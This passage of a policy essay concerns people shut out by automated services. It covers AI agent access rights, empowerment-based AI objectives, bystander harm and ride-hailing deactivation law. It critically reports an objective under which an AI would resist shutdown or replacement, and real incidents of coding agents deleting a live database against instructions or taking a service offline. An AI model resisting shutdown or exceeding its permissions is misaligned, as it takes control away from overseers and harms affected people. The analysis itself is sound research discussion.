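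The ruling was a limited win for users. The court held that Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws, but that holding does not require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*), and it can also use technical barriers. By September 21, Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

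### Who should decide whether an agent gets in?

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who decides whether a user may have software do what she may already do by hand in her own account. They treat this as a question about property, and define a delegation right as her authority to appoint an automated proxy that acts in her name, does only what she could do herself, and stops when she tells it to.

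Their model has a user, an agent company and a platform. Each first spends money or effort that is useful mainly in this relationship. The user sets up her preferences, the agent company adapts its software to the platform, and the platform works on security. They cannot settle every detail by contract beforehand, so they bargain over the gains later. The model divides those gains by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could join. The agent company receives

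(2*V* + *UA* + *AP* − 2*UP*) ÷ 6

where *V* is the value of all three cooperating, after subtracting the cost of security and privacy risks. *UA* is what the user and agent company could achieve without the platform's cooperation, and *AP* and *UP* are the values for the other two pairs.

*UA* is zero if the platform has a veto, because the platform can shut the agent out, and positive if the user has control. Suppose an improvement to a shopping agent costs $3.20, adds $9 to *V* and $3 to *UA*, and changes nothing else. Under the veto, the agent company gets back a third of $9, or $3, so it doesn't make the improvement. Under user control, it also gets a sixth of $3, or $0.50, for a total of $3.50, so it goes ahead. Economists call this a hold-up problem, where people invest too little because someone else can take much of the return afterwards.

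Under user control, the agent company has too little incentive to reduce risk, because it receives only a third of the benefit and the rest goes to the user and the platform. If a $1 safeguard would prevent $2 of fraud, the company would get back only about 67 cents, so it skips the safeguard. The model also includes harm to outsiders, who take no part in the bargaining. For instance, an agent that summarises a group chat reads messages from people who never agreed to that.

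Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certification. If an agent meets a published safety standard, it gets the protection it would have under user control, and the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform can still veto agents that fail. The standard would cover matters such as the user's explicit permission, limits on traffic and data collection, reliable logs, and responsibility for mistakes. Agents that compare products would need lighter checks than agents that make payments. Where the platform competes with the agent company, Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight, since the platform could otherwise use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival.

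They illustrate the three systems with a simulation, using parameters they chose for the purpose.

| Who decides | Agent company's investment (ideal: 1.89) | Value lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Platform, unless the agent is certified | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Removing the veto barely changes investment. Nearly all the improvement comes from the safety standard, which makes the agent company spend more than it otherwise would. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the best standard in their simulation requires more than the company would choose to do, so certification might need subsidies or other support.

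The simulation is weak evidence on safety, because risk reduces output by less than half a percent even under the platform's veto. A platform that thinks agents are dangerous would reject that assumption. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the model's formula gives an output of about 16.8 for the listed ideal investments, while the paper reports 12.39. Recalculating from the listed investments leaves the three systems in the same order, but the percentages deserve little weight.

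The argument for certification is more convincing than the numbers. Certification would let platforms keep out dangerous agents while making it harder for them to exclude agents that are merely inconvenient. A certified agent would get notice of a problem, a chance to fix it and an appeal, which is more than Gwen got from the dispatcher.

### Agents as new gatekeepers

In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Boulos (2025) argues for a broader right, under which people could use whatever tools they choose to reach both their data and the systems they depend on. Unlike Zhang and Xu, who focus on investment, Boulos is concerned with liberty. Platforms use AI to hold people's attention or set the highest fare they will pay, and he thinks a loyal agent could counter this. He considers antitrust law insufficient because it deals with monopolies, while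 companies throughout the industry refuse access.

Boulos supports the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill that would make large platforms build interfaces through which outside agents could inspect people's personal data and potentially remove it. He notes that its sponsors first drafted it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users. But the scandal is also a reason to certify outside agents before giving them access, since the firm was itself an outsider. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents, and would benefit from the right he proposes.

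Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are warier of both sides in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*. A platform loses advertising revenue when an agent shops without looking at the adverts. It can build its own agent or charge outside developers for access, but neither stops an agent that clicks through the ordinary website as a person would. Lin, Zhu and colleagues therefore expect some platforms to consider hidden interference, such as page elements that people overlook but that confuse software, though they do not recommend it.

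The agent company could then become the new gatekeeper. Suppose Gwen asks her agent for a taxi and it always picks the firm that pays it a commission. She now depends on the agent company's ranking instead of the dispatcher's. Lin and colleagues conclude that nobody should presume that either platforms or agent companies represent users. They suggest checking whether users can see why the agent chose something, whether a platform's restrictions address a demonstrable risk and also apply to its own agent, and whether people can change agents and take their preferences with them.

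The last question is especially important for exit rights. If Gwen handles her taxis, bank and pharmacy through one agent, losing her account with that agent could cut her off from all three until she relearns how to use them without it. The agent would itself be an AI intermediary, and she would need a fallback from it too.

### When every provider refuses

These measures help people who have another provider to switch to. A delegation right applies only to an account the user already has, so it can't get Farid back onto the dispatcher. His agent could apply to 50 lenders overnight, but they might all refuse, and some of the applications could leave marks on his credit file. The lenders may also rely on similar models or data.

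Even firms that decide separately may have good commercial reasons to refuse the same people. Suppose one of Calder's taxi firms considers accepting 100 riders whom the dispatcher has removed. Ninety are like Gwen and would earn the firm $5 a ride in profit. The other ten would damage the car or fail to pay, costing the firm $60 a ride. If each takes one ride, the firm earns $450 from the first group and loses $600 on the second. Unless it can tell the two groups apart, it will do better to refuse all 100.

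The firm could break even by charging the 90 good riders about $1.67 more per ride. Gwen takes six rides a week to and from dialysis, so she would pay about $10 more a week because of the dispatcher's mistake, and she might find that worthwhile. Competition could therefore give her a fallback at a higher price, if a firm were willing to try. Colin's main obstacle is the danger to the driver. A surcharge doesn't remove that danger, and switching rules don't require any firm to accept him.

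## AI agents designed to keep people's options open

Some AI researchers would start with the dispatcher itself. If its objective gave it a reason to keep people's options open, it might not strand Gwen in the first place. Courts, regulators, human reviewers and rival firms act on the dispatcher from outside, mostly after it has refused someone.

An AI that protects Gwen's taxi account wouldn't have to know where she wanted to go. An assistant that guesses people's goals will sometimes guess wrong, and goals change, but a working account can get her to dialysis or to a funeral. The hard part is measuring people's options well enough to build an AI's objective from them.

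### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one measure of success that would suit any animal or robot. A bacterium does better near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status, and a person with money, roughly because each can then do more. Players of the board game Othello similarly found that having more available moves is usually a good sign.

Counting available actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world and its later sensor readings as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that the readings could carry about the actions:

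empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the sensor reading afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information, or how much one can learn about *A* from *S*. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

Someone with four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, has 2 bits of empowerment, because she can tell from the lamps which button she pressed. If every button lights the same lamp, or the lamps come on at random, she has none. She also has none if she can't see the lamps, since empowerment includes only control the agent can perceive.

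Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent that increases its own empowerment. Later researchers designed AI assistants to increase a human's empowerment instead. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this approach to coding assistants, which often start with a useful suggestion and then add code the programmer didn't want. The method needs no human feedback during training, and the assistant doesn't have to infer the programmer's intent.

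### From one person's options to everyone's

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider channel capacity a poor guide for an AI that serves people because it has no clear connection to whether people can reach their goals, does not account for their mistakes, and covers only one person at a time. They derive most of their own formulas from properties that a good measure should have, such as treating everyone alike.

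The first formula gives *C*, a person's capability to attain a particular goal. A goal can be any situation the person might want, and *C* is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, reduced for any delay. If each day of waiting multiplies *C* by 0.99, a ride that is certain to arrive in two weeks counts as 0.87. That would be far too high for Gwen, so the AI would also have to predict that she might not live to take the ride.

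Individual power, *I*, combines a person's capabilities across all the goals they might have:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + …)

The logarithm expresses power in bits, so doubling the number of guaranteed options adds one bit. The reliability parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which makes guaranteed options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly for symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log₂ *k* bits of power. With ζ = 2, someone who faces *k* equally likely outcomes and can't influence them has −log₂ *k* bits.

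Total power, *P*, combines individuals:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

The inequality parameter ξ (xi) can be any positive number. At ξ = 1, a person with *k* guaranteed options adds 1/*k* to the sum in brackets, and total power rises as the sum falls. Going from one option to two lowers the sum by 1/2, while going from eight to nine lowers it by only 1/72.

The full objective also gives lower scores to futures in which people's power is uncertain or uneven over time. The AI favours high-scoring actions but does not always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power, and an AI that maximised the score might seriously damage that aspect.

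### A car that comes half the time

Suppose Gwen needs to get to hospital after the buses have stopped. She can always stay at home, and the dispatcher sends a car with probability *p*. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(1 + *p*²). If the car always comes, she has 1 bit, the same as a free choice between two things. If it comes half the time, she has log₂(1.25), or 0.32 bits, so halving the reliability reduces her power by about two-thirds.

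If she could ask for a car to the hospital or to her grandson's house, and each request worked half the time, she would have 0.58 bits, still less than one dependable ride would give her.

Klyubin's older measure, channel capacity, also gives 0.32 bits for the car that comes half the time, so it already rewards reliability. It gives higher values than Heitzig and Potham's measure only for very poor fallbacks. A car that comes one time in ten is worth 0.05 bits by Klyubin's measure and 0.01 by theirs. The bigger change is in how their objective combines values across people.

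If one rider has eight certain options, another has two, and ξ is 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, so total power is 0.68 bits. The dispatcher can offer one of them two more options.

| Who gets the two options | Sum | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 | 0.68 bits |
| The rider with eight | 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6 | 0.74 bits |
| The rider with two | 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375 | 1.42 bits |

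By this measure, the same two options do over twelve times as much good if they go to the rider who has less. The values 2 and 1 are within the ranges Heitzig and Potham allow. Their discount factor must be below 1, so these figures, which ignore delay, are what the formulas approach as the factor gets close to 1.

An AI with this objective would therefore lean towards a dependable minimum for everyone. It gains little from giving well-served riders more choice or from offering the worst-served riders a fallback that often fails. Gwen's account is an example of such a minimum, since removing it would take away her only certain way of leaving home at night.

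### How firm is the floor?

Heitzig and Potham prove that, at ξ = 1, if the AI takes away a person's last choice between two certain options, no gain to one other person who also starts with two can make up for the loss. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, connects this result to the philosophical idea of minimal individual rights.

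The protection weakens quickly as more people gain. If two of Gwen's neighbours each go from two options to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the change counts as an improvement under the objective even though Gwen loses her last choice. To rule out every such trade when *n* neighbours start with two options each, ξ must be at least log₂(*n* + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand neighbours and 20 for a million. At such values the AI would consider almost only the worst-off person in the city. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and again defend it by pointing to minimal rights.

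Colin's case shows the opposite problem. Suppose a ride would raise him from one option to two, while an assault would reduce his driver from eight options to one. In the simplest version of the objective, sending the car takes 1/2 off the sum, and an assault adds 7/8. If both effects lasted equally long, the AI would send the car unless the chance of an assault was above 57%. If the injury lasted a thousand times as long as the benefit of the ride, the threshold would fall to about 0.06%. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but its reluctance here would depend heavily on how long it predicted the harm would last.

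The objective also treats all goals alike. A trip to dialysis and a trip to the cinema each count as one option, and dialysis matters more only if the AI correctly predicts what happens to Gwen without treatment. This fits poorly with exit rights, which are mainly about critical resources. A company could improve Gwen's score by cancelling her hospital rides and offering her several new radio stations at home. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list of goals invites distortion and manipulation. One remedy they propose is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. That would make the score harder to rig, but it still wouldn't give dialysis more weight than the radio.

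### Menus, commitments and off switches

Heitzig and Potham spend much of their paper working out how an AI with this objective would behave in simple situations. Several of their results would help Gwen. For example, the AI would make binding commitments about its conduct, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. If the dispatcher promised never to close an account without a week's notice, Gwen could arrange next week's treatment with some confidence.

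An AI designed to keep people's options open would also double-check some orders. Suppose a person picks the wrong option 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%. Without a confirmation, the person's capability to get what they wanted is 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. An AI that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

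Critics of empowerment worry that an AI which values options will stop people from using them up. Someone who spends her savings on a holiday has fewer options afterwards, but she may still want the holiday. Heitzig and Potham answer that their AI might ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible but would eventually obey, because an option that the AI never lets anyone take isn't an option. That is a good answer for a single command in a toy model, but it is less clear what the AI would do about a person who keeps spending.

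The results on menus depend heavily on the AI's model of human behaviour. People make more mistakes when they have too many choices, so the AI offers about *e*^β − 1 options (with ζ = 2), where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For β = 2 that is about six options, and for β = 1 it is about two. A dispatcher that underestimated Gwen because she is old would give her a shorter menu and count this as helping her. If it overestimated her, it would count options in an app she can't use as available to her. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the human model could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent teams to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

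The off switch is the most troubling case. Heitzig and Potham's AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because people who rely on its help would permanently lose power. In one numerical example, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven. So the more Calder depends on its dispatcher, the stronger the dispatcher's reason to resist replacement. Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would resist only when this increased total human power, so it may not be a fault, but the AI would be relying on its own estimate of how much people need it.

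Designers could better address dependence by making the AI assume that, at each step, there is a small probability that it will break down or even turn against people. It should then avoid policies that leave people helpless without it. A dispatcher built this way would have a reason to pass some bookings to Calder's two small taxi firms to keep them in business, which is close to what supporters of competition want.

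These predictions don't deserve much weight yet, because the 2026 paper consists of proofs and informal arguments about stylised cases and leaves experiments to a companion paper. The 2025 version reports one experiment in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the human's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. The experiment included only one human, so it couldn't test how the objective distributes power between people.

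### Helping one person at another's expense

Most AI agents will work for somebody in particular. Suppose every commuter in Calder has an agent that reserves a taxi the night before. Each agent does its job well, but in the morning no taxi is left for Gwen.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). They calculate the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, looking three moves ahead at each step, first with a reference assistant that acts at random and then with the trained assistant. If the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander. Their measure differs slightly from Klyubin's because it uses the information that people's actions actually carry rather than the most they could carry.

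Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates worlds of 5 × 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained an assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by working out the user's goal and helping with that. They tested 400 layouts, 100 at each of four levels of capability.

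| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power: empowerment objective | Bystander loses power: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. Greater capability didn't always hurt bystanders. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, which Yang and colleagues think made it less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

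Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the most striking result, in the last row of the table. The goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove it. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing. If they are right, the bystander was safer with the other assistant because of a modelling shortcut, and a slightly different calculation of the user's empowerment might have removed the protection.

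The percentages include any loss, however small, so an assistant with no real effect on bystanders would score around 50% by chance. The figures in the first two rows are therefore hard to interpret, but 96% is clearly bad. The generator also starts each user in a spot that boxes can block, so the layouts are more cramped than most real settings.

Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the baseline, which here is a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it would never help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box, so the trained one counts as having disempowered the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. People have the same argument about whether a taxi company harms a poor suburb it has never served.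 The company has taken nothing from the residents, but it could have helped them.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, the ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their goals less often as a result. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to how much weight each person should get, and that the method would be hard to scale to many bystanders.

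This is a commercial problem as well as a technical one. A commuter who pays for an agent probably wants it to get her a taxi, and may switch to one that puts her first if hers keeps leaving taxis for other people. She would have to give up even more under Heitzig and Potham's objective, because it gives extra weight to whoever has the fewest options.

### Limits, stop buttons and undo

Other researchers try to give people better control over what an agent does without changing its objective. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database although he had told it to make no changes, and he found out only afterwards. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours while trying to fix a bug. The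 people who lost the service had never used the agent.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types and found every type among both closely supervised and largely independent agents. What people could see, stop or undo depended on both the agent's setup and its underlying model. Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between approving every step and handing over the whole job. For example, Gwen might let her agent book any ride under $30, with two minutes for her to cancel, but require it to ask before closing an account or agreeing to new terms.

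The databases contain only failures that somebody reported, so they can't show how often agents fail. The search also missed some relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it left out and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the 695 are about three-quarters of the relevant cases. All 23 fit existing categories, so the list of failure types is probably more complete than the list of incidents.

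Stopping an agent altogether is a crude form of control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes ways to step in temporarily and then let the system carry on. With a self-parking car, a driver might pause it while some children pass, or take the wheel for a moment to avoid a tree. For decisions about individual cases, Herrmann's main levels are:

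- rejecting the decision until new information arrives
- changing the decision in this case
- changing the data, threshold or rule behind it for this case

All three could help Gwen. Someone at the dispatcher could put her removal on hold, restore her account, or stop the disputed fares from counting towards her fraud score. An emergency stop couldn't do any of this without cutting off everyone else in Calder.

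*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that look after a person's health or habits over many years. Its example is an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. Another reminder would be right if she forgot, but not if she had decided to stop taking it. The paper proposes that such agents choose how to help within limits set by consent, reversibility and user control, and that developers measure whether people keep the ability to choose, refuse and recover. It outlines a research programme and doesn't report a test of the proposal.

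These controls usually belong to whoever uses or runs the agent. Gwen can set a spending limit for her own booking agent, but the dispatcher controls the pause button on the fraud model, and Calder's bystanders have no button. Better controls would make competent human review much easier, because the reviewer could correct one case without switching off the system. But the excluded person would still have no way to make the reviewer use them.

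### Why would a company choose this objective?

Calder's dispatcher makes money from rides, and it could lose some of that money if it were designed to put effort into helping the worst-served riders. The change wouldn't necessarily help it compete, since the riders who benefit most may be the least profitable customers.

Training an AI to please its users doesn't solve this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems trained for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long run. Ratings also exclude the riders a dispatcher has removed, so its average score could rise after it drops Gwen.

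Heitzig and Potham suggest a version that a company might find easier to accept. The AI would pursue its operator's ordinary aims, such as profit, but could take only actions that aren't expected to reduce total human power in the long run. However, the rule measures reductions from the power people have now. If Gwen has already lost her account, keeping her out doesn't reduce the total, so the rule would allow it. Because the rule applies to a total, the dispatcher could also sometimes offset one rider's loss with gains to several others.

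A regulator could require the objective, but would then have to check the list of goals, the model of how people behave and the seven adjustable parameters. A company could greatly change who gets a car by slightly changing any of these. It would be much easier to check how many riders had lost their accounts and how long they had waited to get them back.

Even a dispatcher that really followed the objective would give Gwen a weaker guarantee than any step on the ladder. She would keep her account only because the calculation favoured her, and she could lose it after a software update. She would also have no promise to enforce in court. The AI's tendency to make commitments could help if the company wrote those commitments into its contract with riders. If the contract said that no account would close until a person had heard the rider's side, Gwen could hold the company to that, whatever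 objective its software followed.

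## The case for leaving providers free to refuse

A company might have better reasons than cost to refuse such a contract. If a ride-hailing company has to hear a driver's side before closing his account, it sometimes has to keep sending him passengers in the meantime. Uber and Lyft made this argument in federal court in 2026, in a dispute over a New York City law that would have required them to justify most removals. The judge blocked the law, but his reason was its effect on the companies' contracts.

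### What Local Law 52 required

Local Law 52 barred the largest ride-hailing companies, in practice Uber and Lyft, from removing a driver without just cause or a "bona fide economic reason", unless another law required the removal. The bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024) sets out the main exceptions. A company could remove a driver immediately for fraud or account sharing, or if someone alleged egregious misconduct such as violence, sexual harassment, sexual assault or discrimination. In other cases it had to give 14 days' notice.

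A removed driver could try to settle the matter with the company or ask the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to investigate. If the department found the removal wrongful, the driver could regain the account and receive back pay. The law also applied to removals as far back as 2019. According to Quartz, Uber said in its complaint that this would let more than 12,000 drivers it had removed in the city since July 2019 ask for reinstatement.

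Some details of the law were still unsettled. Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion piece from a libertarian magazine, complains that the law defined an economic reason as a "proportionate reduction in volume of sales or profit" without explaining what that meant. DCWP's *Requirements for HVFHV Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026) contains draft rules to clarify the definition and other requirements, including a policy of progressive discipline. But DCWP was taking comments on the draft until August 5, after the law was due to take effect on July 28.

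Mayor Eric Adams vetoed the bill because he expected it to create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy. The council overrode him in January 2026 by 46 votes to 5.

### Acting on a suspicion

Uber sued on June 9 and Lyft a day later. Both said the law would force them to keep unsafe drivers, including some accused of sexual misconduct. Stempel reported for Reuters that Uber also thought the notice period could allow "retaliation" against passengers who had complained.

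If the bill summary is right, the companies overstated the danger, because an allegation of assault was enough for immediate removal. Reason describes a narrower exception. It says the law defined egregious conduct as "imminent danger to other persons", and that the council rejected wording that would have covered any conduct that endangers others. The difference matters when passengers report a driver for nodding off at the wheel. He hasn't attacked or harassed anyone, so the company might have to argue over whether the danger is "imminent" while he keeps driving.

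The companies have a better argument in cases where nobody can prove misconduct. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by a member of NY Taxi Workers Alliance on driver deactivation* (2024), a driver describes the passenger complaints behind a removal from Uber. One came from a young woman whom the driver had dropped off at 3 a.m., after telling her that the car would wait until she was inside. The driver meant this kindly, but she may have seen it as a stranger watching her front door. An investigation could establish exactly what happened and still not find misconduct, but a company that is free to refuse could remove the driver anyway because it doesn't want passengers to feel that way.

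How sure should a company have to be? Let *p* be the chance that an accusation is true, *H* the harm from keeping a guilty driver and *L* the harm from removing an innocent one. Removal does less harm on average if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

If removing an innocent driver is as harmful as keeping a guilty one, removal is justified when guilt is more than 50% likely, which matches the more-likely-than-not standard that Seattle applies to couriers. If keeping a guilty driver is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9%. A company that must prove guilt is more likely than not will then keep some drivers it would be better to remove. Uber objected even more strongly to New York's rule, which required officials and judges to presume a removal was unjust until the company showed otherwise.

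But a company left to itself will probably require too little evidence before removing a driver. It loses very little by removing an innocent driver, because another one takes the trips, while the driver in the 2024 testimony still owed payments on a $60,000 investment in a car. Keeping a guilty driver can be very expensive. BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that on June 1 Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in nationwide litigation that accused drivers of sexual misconduct, and Lyft faced 54. Those suits give Uber a good reason to act on weak evidence. They also suggest that Uber hasn't always removed dangerous drivers when it was free to do so.

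### Teaching people to evade the rules

The companies also worry about what they would have to disclose. Uber argued that sharing riders' comments, ratings and complaints with drivers under investigation would violate its right to free speech, put riders' privacy at risk and help fraudsters avoid detection. It repeated the last point in October, when it joined Instacart and Amazon in suing over a separate New York law on couriers. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, quotes the complaint's claim that details would give couriers "information they could exploit to evade Uber's fraud-detection mechanisms".

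Rules that rely on indirect signs of fraud are easier to evade once people know them. Suppose Calder's dispatcher investigates any driver whose detours add more than 10% to fares. A dishonest driver who knows the figure can add 9% to every fare. On 100 trips a week at $15 each, he would take $135 a week that his passengers don't owe. A rule against assault doesn't have this problem, because drivers can comply with it only by not assaulting people.

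Innocent people can show the indirect signs too. In Walk-Morris's *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (2026), an article in The American Prospect, driver Gregory Hardin says that Uber flagged his account when he logged in from a new iPhone and removed him two weeks after he bought it. An unfamiliar phone could mean that somebody else is using the account. If Uber had told Hardin what the problem was, he could have produced a receipt, but someone who rents out an account would learn from the same explanation not to switch phones.

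A company could often tell the driver which event it is asking about without revealing its detection method. Farid needs the dates of the disputed trips to point to the roadworks, but not the 10% figure. If the method itself is disputed, someone independent could inspect it in confidence, much as the EU's Court of Justice has said regulators and courts should do when a credit bureau claims a trade secret.

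Protecting passengers who complain is harder. Instacart says that even "limited detail" can let a worker "identify the customers who filed the report". The 3 a.m. complaint supports this, since the driver evidently knew who had made it. Removing the driver faster wouldn't have helped the passenger much, because the driver had already seen where she lived. In such a case, a company may have to choose between giving the accused driver a useful hearing and protecting the passenger's identity.

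### Freedom of contract and the price of bad risks

Some opponents of guarantees would object even if every driver were honest and every passenger safe, because they believe the law should let either a driver or a platform end their agreement. Drivers can stop working for Uber at any time without giving a reason. Most American employees can also lose their jobs without just cause, so Local Law 52 would have given self-employed drivers more protection than the average office worker has. New York had already imposed a just-cause rule on fast-food chains in 2021, but such laws are rare.

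Ending the agreement affects the two sides very differently. When a driver leaves, Uber loses one of tens of thousands of drivers in the city, while a full-time driver who loses the account may lose all the income that was paying for the car. Freedom of contract is more persuasive as a claim about who should bear risks. Few people think a lender should have to finance every borrower, however unlikely repayment is.

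Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 and gets nothing back from borrowers who default. It has 900 applicants with a 2% chance of default and 100 with a 30% chance. Ignoring its other costs, it can break even at about 2% interest if it lends only to the first group. If it has to lend to everyone, 4.8% of its borrowers default and it must charge about 5%, so each low-risk borrower pays roughly $30 more. If half of the low-risk borrowers then leave for a lender that can still refuse applicants, the rate has to rise to about 7.6%, and more of those who stayed will want to leave.

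If all lenders had a duty to lend, good borrowers couldn't move to a more selective lender, though some might choose not to borrow. Those who did borrow would still pay for other people's defaults. A government that wants riskier borrowers to have credit could subsidise their loans itself, which would spread the cost beyond other borrowers.

### The injunction of July 21

Judge Gregory Woods of the federal district court in Manhattan granted both companies a preliminary injunction a week before the law was due to take effect. He relied mainly on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which bars states, and therefore cities, from passing laws that impair the obligations of contracts. The clause has lost much of its force. In 1934, for example, the Supreme Court let Minnesota give homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure during the Depression.

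Courts now apply a three-step test, which Judge Woods had used in an earlier dispute over food delivery apps, *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (Woods, 2023). The court asks whether the law substantially impairs existing contracts, whether it has a significant and legitimate public purpose, and whether it pursues that purpose by reasonable and necessary means. In 2026, Woods found that Uber and Lyft would probably succeed in showing that Local Law 52 "substantially impairs" their contracts with drivers, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (2026).

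The city also failed to show a sufficient public purpose. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, quotes Woods's conclusion that the law probably "protects a narrow class of drivers" and doesn't advance the broader interest that the Constitution requires. According to *Reason*, Woods noted that Uber had removed only about 1% of its drivers. *Reason* adds that if Lyft removed the same share, the total would be just under 900 people.

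That reasoning looks weaker given Uber's own complaint, in which the company counted more than 12,000 removals since 2019 to show how burdensome the law would be. That is roughly one removal for every seven drivers now working in the city, so the group affected over seven years is much larger than it seems from a single year. A just-cause rule also benefits people who never lose their accounts, because they can turn down a dangerous trip or argue with the company with less fear of removal.

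The companies' figures on why they remove drivers are hard to interpret. They attributed more than 92% of removals to safety and fraud, according to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*. But Uber's Josh Gold told the council in 2024 that city taxi rules accounted for 99% of removals, and that many of the rest involved serious allegations or fraud (citymeetings.nyc, *Types of deactivation cases and their prevalence*, 2024). Both figures could be right if the companies count many rule-driven removals as safety cases, or leave them out of the 92% figure. Which of these is true matters a lot, because Local Law 52 exempted removals that another law required. The published figures don't show how many drivers lost their accounts through a company's own judgement.

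The 92% is also based on the companies' suspicions, some of which are wrong. If that share held for the 12,000, about 11,000 removals would be for suspected safety problems or fraud. A 5% error rate among those alone would mean about 550 drivers removed by mistake.

The injunction lasts only while the case continues, and it was still in place in early November. Law360 reports that unions and workers' rights advocates have told the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, that Woods was wrong to block the law. Even if the companies win, the Contracts Clause protects only agreements that existed when a law was passed. A city could avoid most of the problem by applying a just-cause rule only to drivers who signed up afterwards, and more of it by removing the provision that reaches back to 2019.

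### Why Seattle's law survived

Seattle's ordinance has survived so far, although it too normally requires 14 days' notice. The two rulings don't contradict each other, because the Seattle appeal was about free speech and vagueness, while the New York injunction is based on contracts. Seattle's ordinance also excludes ride-hailing drivers, who are alone in a car with their customers, so safety is a stronger objection to New York's law.

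The Seattle trial judge, Marsha Pechman, had also rejected a claim closer to the freedom to refuse, Uber's argument that having to keep couriers it didn't want restricted its freedom of association. On December 31, 2024, she found that the companies had not shown "any likelihood of success" on the three claims they relied on, Bloomberg Law reported.

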